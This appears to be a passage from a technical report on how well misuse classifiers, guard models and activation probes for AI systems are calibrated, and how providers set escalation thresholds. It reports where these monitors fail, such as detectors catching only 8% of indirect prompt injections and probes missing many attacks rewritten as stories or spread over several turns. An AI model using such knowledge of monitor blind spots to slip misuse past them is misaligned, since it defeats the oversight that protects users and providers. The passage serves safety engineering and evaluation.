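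Chance explains some of the excess, because each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so a rate of up to about 9% would not have been surprising. Most of the combinations exceeded 9%, and removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. The type of prompt mattered as well as the number, because when the researchers set one detector's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, the false positive rate was lower. The study measured false positives at a threshold rather than calibration, but the two are linked. If harmless traffic crosses a threshold twice as often as expected, a flag is only about half as strong a sign of misuse.

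Two detectors of the same design can respond to unfamiliar text in opposite ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset v2, both versions of DeBERTa trained to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and none of the harmful requests, partly because a harmful request need not contain an injection. But it also caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Deepset's detector flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless prompts, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by only 1.2.

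A guard's calibration can depend on which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard on replies from ten language models and found an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. A provider that upgrades its main model may therefore change how well its guard's scores are calibrated, even if the guard stays the same.

Attacks make a large difference too. On jailbreak prompts, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. ECE alone doesn't show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident, but an F1 that high means that at most about 13% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels. If both figures are right, most of the calibration error must come from correct labels that the guard gave with too little confidence.

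### Measured errors in guard models

The largest studies of misuse scores have tested guard models and general-purpose language models rather than probes. The earliest study below, by Liu and colleagues, covered nine guard models and twelve benchmarks. The ranges run from the best to the worst model, with results averaged or pooled over the test sets. All the figures compare a model's confidence in its chosen label with its accuracy.

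| Study | Classifiers | Test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6 guard models | 7 sets of requests | 14–29% |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 guard models | 4 sets of replies | 11–28% |
| Hu | 6 general-purpose models | 7 benchmarks, half harmful | 13–37% |
| Hu | 4 guard models | 6 of the same benchmarks | 8–18% |
| Lek and colleagues | 13 guard models | 7 sets, one of them all harmless | 9–26% |
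| Na | Na's own guard model | a benchmark of text and images | 4.3% |

Overconfidence is the most common finding. Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of several guards on one set of requests, and three of the guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. These were fairly small open models, so the result may not hold for the larger models that providers use as a second stage. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

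A guard that detects unsafe content well can still be poorly calibrated. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the largest version of Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe content best on average, but its ECE was 13.8%. Their own guard ranked it slightly worse but had the lowest ECE, 8.75%. They attribute this to its training, in which the model learns to reconstruct the text under each label instead of predicting the label. This is plausible, but when they compared the two training methods on the same model, they measured only detection, so the comparison doesn't show that their method improved calibration. Both the 8.75% figure and Na's 4.3% come from the developers of the guards being tested.

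The figures also depend on how the guard is tested. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0%. Differences in how the researchers prompted the guard or grouped its scores might explain the gap. So a difference of a few percentage points between guards in separate studies is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

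#### Why these figures do not carry over to live traffic

Most of these benchmarks contain a large share of harmful content, and ECE depends on that share. Hu's results show how much, because they give ECE separately for harmful and harmless items:

| Model | All items, half harmful | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
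| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

In the running example 99.99% of traffic is harmless, so the last column is the better guide to calibration on live traffic, if the harmless traffic resembles the benchmarks' harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of those items, would have an ECE of about 0.73, twice its overall figure. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE on the mixed set, but on live traffic OLMo's would be about a third of Qwen's. OLMo would still be the worse filter, because it misses over half of the harmful items.

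One set that Lek and colleagues used contains only harmless prompts chosen because they look unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito. ECE on this set ranged from 6% to 65%. Live traffic is also almost all harmless, but ordinary prompts are much easier to classify, so ECE on live traffic would probably be lower.

The effect of a calibration error on a benchmark also depends on the score. Suppose that only 75% of the inputs a guard scores at 0.9 on an evenly split benchmark are misuse. After correction for a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk is 0.03% instead of the 0.09% implied by the score, and an operator would treat the two alike. But if only 90% of the inputs scored at 0.999 are misuse, the corrected risk is 0.09% instead of 9%, a hundredfold difference. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm in the scores closest to 1, which operators are also most likely to act on.

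### Measured errors in probes and other small classifiers

There is less evidence on filters that take little compute. McKenzie and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for their three best probes on each of their six test sets. The curves lay mostly above the diagonal, so the probes tended to underestimate how often GPT-4o judged an interaction to be high-stakes. Calibration was especially poor on two of the sets. One has only 86 test examples, which makes its curve unreliable. The other consists of mental-health text, on which the probes also ranked examples badly. The researchers suspect the probes had not learned what high stakes means in that setting. Most of the language-model monitors they tested were also poorly calibrated.

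A score can be too low on a balanced test set and still be far too high on live traffic. Suppose a probe for high-stakes interactions gives a score of 0.6 to test examples of which 80% are positive. If only 1 live exchange in 10,000 were positive, correcting for that base rate would turn the 80% into 0.04%, so a score of 0.6 would be 1,500 times too high. The real error for this probe would be smaller, because high-stakes interactions include ordinary medical questions and are much more common than misuse.

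McKenzie and colleagues could not assume that their poorly calibrated probe was least certain at 0.5, so their two-stage system sent the stronger model the examples closest to the median score.

Some of the worst figures for probes come from medicine. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes that judge whether medical statements are correct, across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their ECE averaged 0.341 and was at least 0.19 in every combination. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. An operator could learn little from a score of 0.5 from that probe without also knowing the statement's style.

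Some linear probes have low calibration error, however. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) measured an ECE of at most 0.010 for two types of probe on scientific papers, Reddit posts, reviews and news, in what it describes as a small-scale analysis. The task may suit probes better. A classifier that is almost always right and almost always certain has an ECE near zero, even if its scores in doubtful cases are poorly calibrated.

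Small text classifiers can be wrong in the other direction, giving attacks very low scores. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, a prompt-injection detector with 86 million parameters. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.571 even after the researchers adjusted its scores. This figure depends heavily on the test set, which was 88.2% attacks, and the researchers warn against applying it to live traffic.

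The average score of the attacks that Prompt Guard missed is a more useful result, because it does not depend on the share of attacks in the test set. Before any adjustment, this average was 0.0107, which means Prompt Guard gave these attacks, on average, about a 99% probability of being harmless. The commercial model Jev gave the attacks it missed an average score of 0.163. A system that escalates only doubtful exchanges, such as those scored between 0.1 and 0.9, would probably not send most of Prompt Guard's misses to the second stage.

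## Whether correct threshold decisions are enough

A filter trained on balanced data may give a score of 0.9 to exchanges that carry a 0.09% risk of misuse. Such a filter can still work well, because a first stage only compares each score with a threshold. This suggests an argument that providers do not need calibrated scores:

1. The provider uses the score only to decide whether to escalate an exchange.
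2. The provider sets the threshold from error rates that it has measured on representative traffic.
3. The score ranks exchanges well around the threshold, so that those above it really are more likely to be misuse than those below it.
4. These conditions last for as long as the threshold is in use.

If all four premises are true, the filter already escalates the right exchanges, and calibration adds nothing to the decision.

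### Why rescaling cannot change a decision

The core of the argument is a short proof. Let s be a score, τ the threshold, and g any strictly increasing function, which means that g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b. Then

s > τ exactly when g(s) > g(τ)

Because g is strictly increasing, a score s is above, equal to or below the threshold τ exactly when g(s) is above, equal to or below g(τ). A provider that replaces every score s with g(s) and the threshold τ with g(τ) therefore escalates the same exchanges, with the same recall, false positive rate and precision.

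Correcting scores for the base rate is a change of this kind. In the running example, the correction turns a score of 0.95 into a risk of 0.19% and a threshold of 0.91 into a threshold of 0.1%, so the exchange is above the threshold both before and after the correction.

This holds only if the software keeps different scores apart. Once it has rounded 0.996 and 0.9999 to 1.00, no threshold can separate them.

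The proof shows that rescaling the scores can't improve the decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions are good. Their quality depends on the ranking and on where the provider sets the threshold.

### Good labels from bad probabilities

Naive Bayes is the standard example of a classifier that makes good decisions despite inaccurate probability estimates. Domingos and Pazzani (1997) set out to explain why in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. They compared it with three more elaborate methods on 28 public data sets, ranging from medical diagnosis to chess endgames. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, while the others averaged between 76.2% and 77.6%. Many of the data sets had strongly dependent features, which violated the independence assumption, but the degree of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's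 performance relative to each of the other methods.

Their explanation depends on the difference between two ways of measuring errors. Squared error measures how far an estimated probability is from the true one. Zero-one loss counts only wrong labels, all equally. In one of their examples, the true probability that a case belongs to a class is 0.51, and naive Bayes estimates 0.99. The squared error is large, but the best label is the same for both probabilities. Under zero-one loss with two classes, naive Bayes gives the best possible label whenever its estimate is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability.

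Domingos and Pazzani also work through a case of double counting. Two classes are equally common, and a classifier sees three features, two of which are copies of each other. Let p be the probability of the positive class given the copied feature alone, and q the probability given the other feature alone. The best rule and the naive Bayes rule for choosing the positive class are:

best: q > 1 − p

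naive Bayes: q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.6, the best rule requires q to be above 0.40 and naive Bayes requires it to be above 0.31. Naive Bayes therefore gives the wrong label only when q is between 0.31 and 0.40. If every combination of p and q were equally likely, the two rules would agree about 90% of the time.

A more general theorem in the paper shows that naive Bayes gives the best label in half the space of possible combinations of the true probability and the classifier's own two class scores. The 28 data sets are better evidence that naive Bayes works in practice, because a classifier whose scores had nothing to do with the truth would also be right in half of that space.

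#### Rare classes

Zero-one loss is a poor measure for a misuse filter because it counts missing a request for help with a weapon the same as sending a harmless request for further review. Domingos and Pazzani recognise that some errors are more serious than others, as in medical diagnosis, but leave the analysis of such cases to future work.

They also prove that naive Bayes can learn a rule that requires several features to occur together, unless the class is very rare. They call that exception artificial because such a rare class would hardly affect accuracy, but the purpose of misuse screening is to detect a rare class.

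Suppose an exchange is misuse only if it contains both of two words. Each word occurs in 2% of harmless exchanges, but never together with the other. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, naive Bayes compares 0.0001 for misuse with about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 for harmless, and gives every exchange that contains both words a score of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would miss all 100 cases a day. But the classifier ranks the exchanges perfectly, because every other exchange scores 0, so lowering the threshold to any value between 0 and 0.2 would catch all the misuse with no false alarms.

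Domingos and Pazzani found a similar problem with rules such as "at least 8 of these 25 features", for which naive Bayes wrongly accepts cases with only 6 or 7. They fixed it by adding a constant to the score of one class, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold. In preliminary experiments on such rules with up to 17 features, the change removed every error. It also raised accuracy on a mushroom data set from 93.9% to 96.2%.

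Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives similar advice for when some errors are worse than others. Naive Bayes probabilities are usually too extreme but tend to rank examples correctly, so a developer should find the threshold by experiment. This supports the argument against calibration, as long as the ranking is correct near the threshold.

### The cost of each error and the right cut-off

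Elkan derives the best cut-off from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the true probability that an exchange is misuse, C the cost of escalating a harmless exchange, and M the cost of failing to escalate a case of misuse. Escalating costs (1 − p) × C on average, and not escalating costs p × M. The provider should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × C < p × M

which is the same as

p > C / (C + M)

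Domingos and Pazzani analysed the case where the two errors are equally harmful, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Software often uses this threshold by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the default as "most likely not optimal" and shows how to choose another threshold after training.

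C and M must each be the extra cost of a wrong decision over the correct one. Elkan criticises a widely used set of costs for bank loans because it breaks this rule. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. In misuse screening, a second look uses compute whether or not the exchange is harmless. M is therefore the harm that escalation would have prevented minus the cost of that look, and it should include only misuse that the second stage would catch. C should account for the chance that the second stage wrongly refuses the exchange.

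#### From a cut-off to a score

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false escalation. The cut-off for the probability of misuse is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is ten times the running example's base rate. An exchange reaches it when the evidence favours misuse by 10 to 1. A filter calibrated on balanced training data scores such an exchange at 10/11, or about 0.91, so 0.91 is the right threshold for its raw scores.

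An operator who applied the 0.1% cut-off to the raw scores instead would escalate nearly everything. An exchange with no evidence either way scores 0.5, which is 500 times the cut-off. To score below 0.001, an exchange would need evidence of about 1,000 to 1 that it is harmless, and its real risk would then be below 1 in 10 million. The cost rule requires a true probability, so an operator can apply it directly to the scores only if they are calibrated.

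A developer can also adjust the training data to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Elkan proves a formula for how many harmless examples to keep so that 0.5 becomes the correct threshold. If the data has the same mix as natural traffic and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer would keep 1 harmless exchange in 1,000. In the running example, this leaves about 1,000 harmless exchanges and 100 cases of misuse. With naive Bayes, however, changing the mix of examples affects only the prior, so Elkan sees little reason to expect it to improve decisions.

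#### Double counting at a low cut-off

A low cut-off also removes much of the protection that naive Bayes has at 0.5 against counting evidence more than once. Suppose a classifier counts all its evidence three times, so a likelihood ratio of L becomes L³. With equally common classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the label depends only on whether the ratio is above 1. L³ is above 1 exactly when L is, so the triple counting never changes a label.

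In the running example, a cut-off of 0.1% requires evidence stronger than 10 to 1. L³ exceeds 10 once L exceeds about 2.2, so the filter would start escalating exchanges at a true risk of 0.02%, a fifth of the intended cut-off. The provider could correct this by requiring a ratio of 1,000 instead of 10, since 1,000 is 10³. But this works only if the classifier exaggerates the evidence to the same degree in every exchange.

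#### Costs without calibrated scores

The provider can apply the cost rule to badly calibrated scores if it measures how common misuse is near the threshold. As before, the invented filter gives only three scores. The table shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false escalation before each group is worth escalating.

| Score | Harmless exchanges | Misuse | Share that is misuse | Worth escalating if a miss costs at least |
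|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,015 | 75 | 1.5% | 67 times as much |
| 0.6 | 49,980 | 20 | 0.04% | 2,499 times as much |
| 0.001 | 944,905 | 5 | 0.0005% | 188,981 times as much |

The last column is the number of harmless exchanges divided by the number of misuse cases. It does not depend on the scores, so any change that preserves their order would leave it the same.

The filter escalates exchanges that score 0.9 or 0.6, which is the right choice if a miss costs between about 2,500 and 189,000 times as much as a false escalation. If a false escalation costs a tenth of a cent, escalating those that score 0.6 is worthwhile when a miss does more than about $2.50 of harm. If a miss costs only 1,000 times as much as a false escalation, the provider should raise the threshold above 0.6. It would then miss 20 more cases of misuse a day but send 49,980 fewer harmless exchanges to the second stage.

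Overall precision would hide this. Of the exchanges the filter escalates, 0.17% are misuse, which is above the 0.1% cut-off only because of the exchanges that score 0.9. To decide whether a threshold is too low, a provider has to look at the exchanges that score just above it.

### Errors in the order of the scores

If the filter ranks exchanges in the wrong order, moving the threshold doesn't help. Suppose that three words always occur together, and that each is four times as common in misuse as in harmless exchanges. The correct likelihood ratio for the phrase is 4, but naive Bayes counts it three times and gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. It therefore ranks an exchange with this phrase above one with a single word whose ratio is 20, even though the second is more likely to be misuse.

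| Exchange contains | Correct ratio | Naive Bayes ratio | Correct risk | Naive Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-word phrase | 4 | 64 | 0.04% | 0.64% |
| The single word | 20 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The risks assume the running example's base rate. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the system should escalate only the exchange with the single word. But any threshold that escalates this exchange also escalates the one with the phrase, because naive Bayes scores the phrase higher.

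Rescaling the final score cannot fix this. An increasing function keeps the two exchanges in the wrong order. A function that mapped 64 to a lower value than 20 would order these two correctly, but it would also lower the scores of exchanges whose correct ratio is 64. Three independent words with a ratio of 4 each, for example, produce the same score as the phrase, and for them it is correct. The final score does not show which kind of exchange it came from.

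A mistake like this can waste much of the second stage's capacity. Suppose that the phrase occurs in 1% of harmless exchanges and 4% of misuse, that the single word occurs in 0.5% and 10%, and that no exchange contains both. The second stage can examine 10,000 of these exchanges a day. If the system escalates the highest naive Bayes scores first, all 10,000 will contain the phrase, and 4 of them will be misuse. In the correct order, the second stage would first examine about 5,000 exchanges with the single word, 10 of which are misuse, and then half of those with the phrase, which would include about 2 more.

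#### Repairing the order

The developer has to change how the classifier weighs the evidence before adding it up. Logistic regression does this by fitting the weights jointly. The developer can also merge dependent features into one, for example by counting a phrase as a single feature.

Merging the two most dependent features can improve naive Bayes less than merging another pair, and can even make it less accurate. Domingos and Pazzani compared merging the most dependent pair with merging the pair that most improved estimated accuracy. They estimated accuracy by leaving out each training example in turn and predicting it from the rest. On the chess data, naive Bayes was 86.8% accurate without a merger, 90.3% after merging the most dependent pair, and 93.4% after merging the pair chosen for accuracy. In an artificial task they designed to show the difference, merging the most dependent pair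 reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent features raised it to 96.9%.

The worst violation of the classifier's assumptions did not cause the most errors, which supports judging a classifier by its decisions. For a misuse filter, though, a developer should compare recall at the planned false positive rate instead of accuracy.

#### Scores from different kinds of traffic

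A filter can also rank exchanges wrongly overall even when it ranks each kind well by itself. For a probe that takes the highest of many token scores, a high score is much weaker evidence of misuse in a long document than in a short question. The filter might score misuse above harmless traffic both among short questions and among long documents. But if one threshold covers both, the system will escalate many long documents that are less risky than some of the short questions it doesn't escalate.

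To rank mixed traffic well, a filter has to give similar scores to exchanges with similar risks, whatever their length or subject, which is much of what calibration requires. If a higher score always meant a higher risk and equal scores meant equal risks, a single increasing function could turn the scores into true probabilities. The argument that calibration is unnecessary therefore assumes something close to calibration, though only near the threshold.

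### Setting thresholds without probabilities

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set thresholds from error rates or flag rates instead of treating scores as probabilities. Their methods differ, but both depend on assumptions about live traffic.

#### Anthropic's flag rates

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their second-stage threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations and used the same target for single-stage systems. This method works with any scores that rank well, and it requires almost no labelling if nearly all the conversations are harmless. It also allows a fair comparison between classifiers whose scores have different scales, because each one flags the same share of the same conversations.

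The flag rate on harmless conversations does not measure how many harmful ones the filter misses. The researchers instead set the first-stage threshold of their early two-stage system by recall on known attacks. A provider that does this has to measure separately how much live traffic the filter escalates.

Both systems had thresholds set on WildChat with a target refusal rate of 0.1%. In the first week after deployment, the system with separate classifiers for requests and replies refused 0.073% of traffic, and the single exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Users therefore had fewer refusals than the test suggested, but the provider could have lowered the thresholds and probably caught more attacks without exceeding the target. One correction factor would not have worked for both systems, because their refusal rates on live traffic were quite different even though they had flagged the same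 share of WildChat.

#### Google DeepMind's weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues minimise the weighted errors described earlier, measured on their validation sets:

loss = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each type of error is measured as a rate on one set of prompts. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions.

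The weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as costly as a miss, but they apply to rates, not to single exchanges. In the running example, one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by 1/999,900, and one more miss raises the miss rate by 1/100. With one set of ordinary traffic and one set of attacks, the contributions to the weighted sum are

one false alarm: 50 / 999,900 ≈ 0.00005

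one miss: 5 / 100 = 0.05

A miss therefore counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the same ratio as in the earlier example. Minimising the weighted sum thus leads to the same cut-off of about 0.1%, if the validation sets resemble live traffic, and nobody has to convert a score into a probability to find it.

The result depends on the base rate, which does not appear in the formula. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were misuse, the same weights would make a miss count as much as only 100 false alarms. A provider that knows how bad each error is but not how common misuse is can't tell whether weights of 50 and 5 are right.

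Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable, but the weight of 2 does not necessarily make one of these count for less than a false alarm on ordinary traffic. That depends on how many security questions there are. If they were 4% as numerous as ordinary prompts, a single false alarm would count the same on either, because 2 / 0.04 = 50. If they were 1% as numerous, a false alarm on a security question would count four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt.

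The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, found that this led to extremely high miss rates, and changed it to 5, so the weights were not derived from estimated costs alone. The table compares the results for the rolling attention probe.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that count as much as one miss, in the running example | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
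| Short attacks missed | 17% | 9% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 10% | 3% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39% | 26% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 70% | 42% |

Revising the weights after seeing the errors they produce is sensible, because people often find it easier to judge a miss rate than to put a number on the harm of a miss. But the final weights then partly reflect what the probe could achieve, so another provider should not treat them as an estimate of the harm each error causes.

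#### Whether the test traffic is representative

Both methods assume that the scores the provider tests resemble those it will see in use. The earlier results for long prompts and for WildChat show that this assumption can fail badly.

An error rate at one threshold doesn't show whether the probe ranks prompts badly or the threshold is just in the wrong place. A probe that flags 82% of ordinary long prompts may still score nearly all long-context attacks higher than those prompts, in which case a separate threshold for long prompts would solve the problem. If the two groups' scores overlap, the provider needs a different probe. To find out, the provider has to compare the scores of harmless and harmful long prompts.

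### When misuse becomes more common

Suppose misuse in the running example triples from 100 to 300 cases a day, while the kinds of misuse and harmless traffic stay the same. Precision rises but the error rates don't change, as in the earlier comparison of base rates.

| | 100 cases a day | 300 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Misuse escalated | 95 | 285 |
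| All exchanges escalated | 55,090 | 55,269 |
| Precision | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| Best raw threshold if a miss costs 1,000 times as much | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The first five rows are for the invented filter, and the last is for a filter calibrated on balanced training data. Its best threshold falls because each exchange now starts with three times the odds of misuse, so a third as much evidence is enough to reach a risk of 0.1%. A provider that kept the threshold at 0.91 would have the same recall and false positive rate, but it would no longer be making the best tradeoff between missed misuse and unnecessary escalations. It would fail to escalate exchanges that score between 0.77 and 0.91, which would now be worth escalating.

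Calibration would not have prevented this. Scores that were accurate before misuse rose would now understate most risks by a factor of about three, and an operator who applied the cost rule to them would make the same mistake. With or without calibrated scores, the provider has to notice that misuse has become more common. Escalated exchanges rise by only 0.3%, too little to stand out. The second stage would show the change more clearly, because its flags would rise from 500 to about 680 a day if its error rates stayed the same.

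Once the provider knows the new base rate, it can correct calibrated scores with arithmetic and keep the cut-off at 0.1%. With uncalibrated scores, it can triple the weight of the misuse examples relative to the harmless ones in its labelled test data, then find the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This takes more work but leads to the same decisions if the test data are large enough. A provider that recorded only the recall and false positive rate at its old threshold can't do this, because it can't work out from them what the rates would be at other thresholds.

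### When the score affects more than one decision

Calibration adds nothing to a single threshold decision if the ranking is good and the provider keeps checking its error rates on live traffic. But the premise that the score is used only to escalate fails even in Anthropic's own system. For an escalated exchange, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine the z of the probe with the z of the second-stage classifier:

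final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z

The size of the probe's score now matters, as well as its position relative to the threshold. If the probe's z is 1 and the classifier's is −1.5, the final z is −0.125. If the developers doubled every probe z and the escalation threshold, the system would escalate the same exchanges. But the final z for this exchange would be 0.425, so with a final threshold of 0 the system would now refuse it. The developers can choose the weights by testing, so neither score has to be a true probability, but both must keep the scale they had in those tests.

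A single threshold is also a problem when the consequences of an error differ from one exchange to the next. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, give this as a particular reason for wanting calibrated probabilities. Elkan's example is credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The bank should therefore refuse a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one, which requires an estimate of that probability.

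Misuse also varies in how much harm it does. If missing a spam request is 50 times as bad as a false escalation, the provider should escalate when the probability of misuse is above about 2%. For help with a nerve agent, a miss might be a million times as bad, so the cut-off would be 1 in a million. A provider with a few types of harm can train a classifier for each and set each threshold from error rates, without calibrating the scores. But it could not check the threshold for the lowest cut-off by labelling live traffic, because it would have to read about a million exchanges near the threshold to find one case of misuse.

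## Uses that depend on the size of the score, and how to recalibrate it

Providers compare scores with a single threshold, but they also average them, add them up and multiply them by estimates of harm. The size of a score affects the result in these other uses, some of which tolerate much larger errors than others.

| Use | What the scores need |
|---|---|
| Ordering a review queue by likelihood | Good ranking |
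| Passing on only uncertain cases | Good ranking, and a known score at which the classifier is least certain |
| Combining two classifiers' scores | Scales that stay the same relative to each other |
| Comparing harm categories or model versions | The same meaning in each category or version |
| Weighing likelihood against severity | Probabilities, or numbers proportional to them |
| Adding up scores over a user's history | Probabilities |
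| Estimating how much misuse there is | Probabilities that are right on average |

### Ordering a review queue

A reviewer who opens exchanges in order from highest score to lowest only needs the scores to rank them well. Hu tested a similar use, in which each language model decides the half of the items it is most confident about and passes the rest to a human. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the error rate on the items it still decided from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. The two models have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), so the difference comes from how well each model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

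### Passing on only the uncertain cases

McKenzie and colleagues use a stronger model to score the exchanges whose probe scores are closest to the median. If they send it 10% of exchanges, these are the ones between the 45th and 55th percentiles. They average the two models' scores for these exchanges and keep the probe's score for the rest.

They chose the median because their probe was imperfectly calibrated. If the share of high-stakes cases rises with the score, a probe is most often wrong where that share is 50%. A calibrated probe gives those cases a score of 0.5, but theirs gave them some other score. Finding that score requires labels, while the median can be computed from recent scores alone.

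The median is a good substitute on their test sets because half of the examples in each are high-stakes. A perfect ranking would put every low-stakes example below the median and every high-stakes one above it, so most mistakes in an imperfect ranking are near the median. In one combination, passing 40% of examples to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same average AUROC as running that model on all of them.

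When misuse is rare, the median score is far from the boundary between misuse and harmless traffic. In the running example, a perfect ranking would put that boundary between the 100th and 101st highest scores, while the median is at about the 500,000th. If the provider passed on the 5.5% of exchanges closest to the median instead of the 5.5% with the highest scores, the second stage would receive one case of misuse every three or four days instead of 95 a day. This assumes that the 5 cases the filter normally misses each day are spread evenly over the unflagged traffic. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the median in deployment, where a high-stakes flag would trigger further checks.

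The useful borderline cases are near the cut-off, which depends on how harmful each of the two errors is and might be a risk of 0.1%. Moving the band to a risk of 50% would not work for the invented filter, because even its highest score corresponds to a risk of only 1.5%. A provider can find the region near the cut-off from calibrated scores or by measuring errors on labelled data, as Google DeepMind did with its two thresholds.

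### Combining two classifiers' scores

Anthropic's final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. It can still be used despite the largest calibration error in misuse scores, which comes from training on too much misuse. Correcting the probe for the running example's base rate would subtract 9.2 from its z and about 5.1 from every final score. If the provider lowered its thresholds to match, every decision would stay the same.

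Scale errors do change decisions, as in the earlier example of doubling every probe z. If an update stretches either classifier's scale, developers have to choose the weights again.

The weighted sum is not a true log-odds, even when both of its inputs are. Suppose two classifiers calibrated on balanced data each give an exchange a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the two scores are independent evidence, the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. Anthropic's formula gives 0.9, which would be right only if the second classifier added no new evidence. This error doesn't matter for a refusal decision, because the provider can set the final threshold from measured flag rates.

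Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weighted each pair of classifiers to let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But equal weights did nearly as well when the probe was combined with the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact weights probably matter little.

Averaging in the system of McKenzie and colleagues is more sensitive to differences in scale, because the final ranking mixes averaged scores with scores from the probe alone. If the stronger model's scores are typically 0.2 lower than the probe's, passing an exchange to that model typically lowers its score by 0.1. The researchers state that their method assumes comparable scales. When the probe was combined with a prompted Gemma-3-1B, the system did much worse than the probe alone. Mismatched scales may have contributed, although Gemma-3-1B was also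 a poor monitor by itself.

### Comparing kinds of harm and model versions

Suppose that a provider has one classifier for spam and another for malware, each calibrated on balanced data. Of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges, 50 are spam requests and 1 is a request for malware, and the provider considers malware 100 times as harmful. A reviewer has time for one more exchange:

| | Spam | Malware |
|---|---|---|
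| Raw score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Raw score × harm | 0.9 | 50 |
| Risk after correcting for the base rate | 0.045% | 0.0001% |
| Risk × harm | 0.00045 | 0.0001 |

The raw scores put the malware exchange far ahead of the spam exchange, but the spam exchange's expected harm is 4.5 times as high. To order the queue correctly, the estimated risks only need to be proportional to the true risks, since doubling every risk leaves the order unchanged. Deciding whether either exchange is worth a reviewer's time requires the true risks.

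A new version of a classifier may also use a different scale. A provider that runs both versions on the same traffic can match their scores by rank. For example, if 5.5% of exchanges score above 0.91 on the old version and 5.5% score above 0.84 on the new one, changing the threshold from 0.91 to 0.84 keeps the second stage's workload the same. This needs no labels, but it does not show whether those exchanges are as risky as before. Matching by rank also fails between kinds of harm, because the top 1% of malware scores may contain far less misuse than the top 1% of spam scores.

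### Adding up scores over a user's history

The sum of a user's calibrated scores is the expected number of misuse exchanges in that user's history. This is true even if the exchanges are related. Raw scores from a classifier calibrated on balanced data give misleading sums, because many small errors add up:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 scored 0.02 | 2 scored 0.9 |
| Sum of raw scores | 2.0 | 1.8 |
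| Sum after correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |

A's raw sum is slightly higher than B's, but B's corrected sum is about nine times A's. A provider that adds up raw scores will tend to flag its heaviest users.

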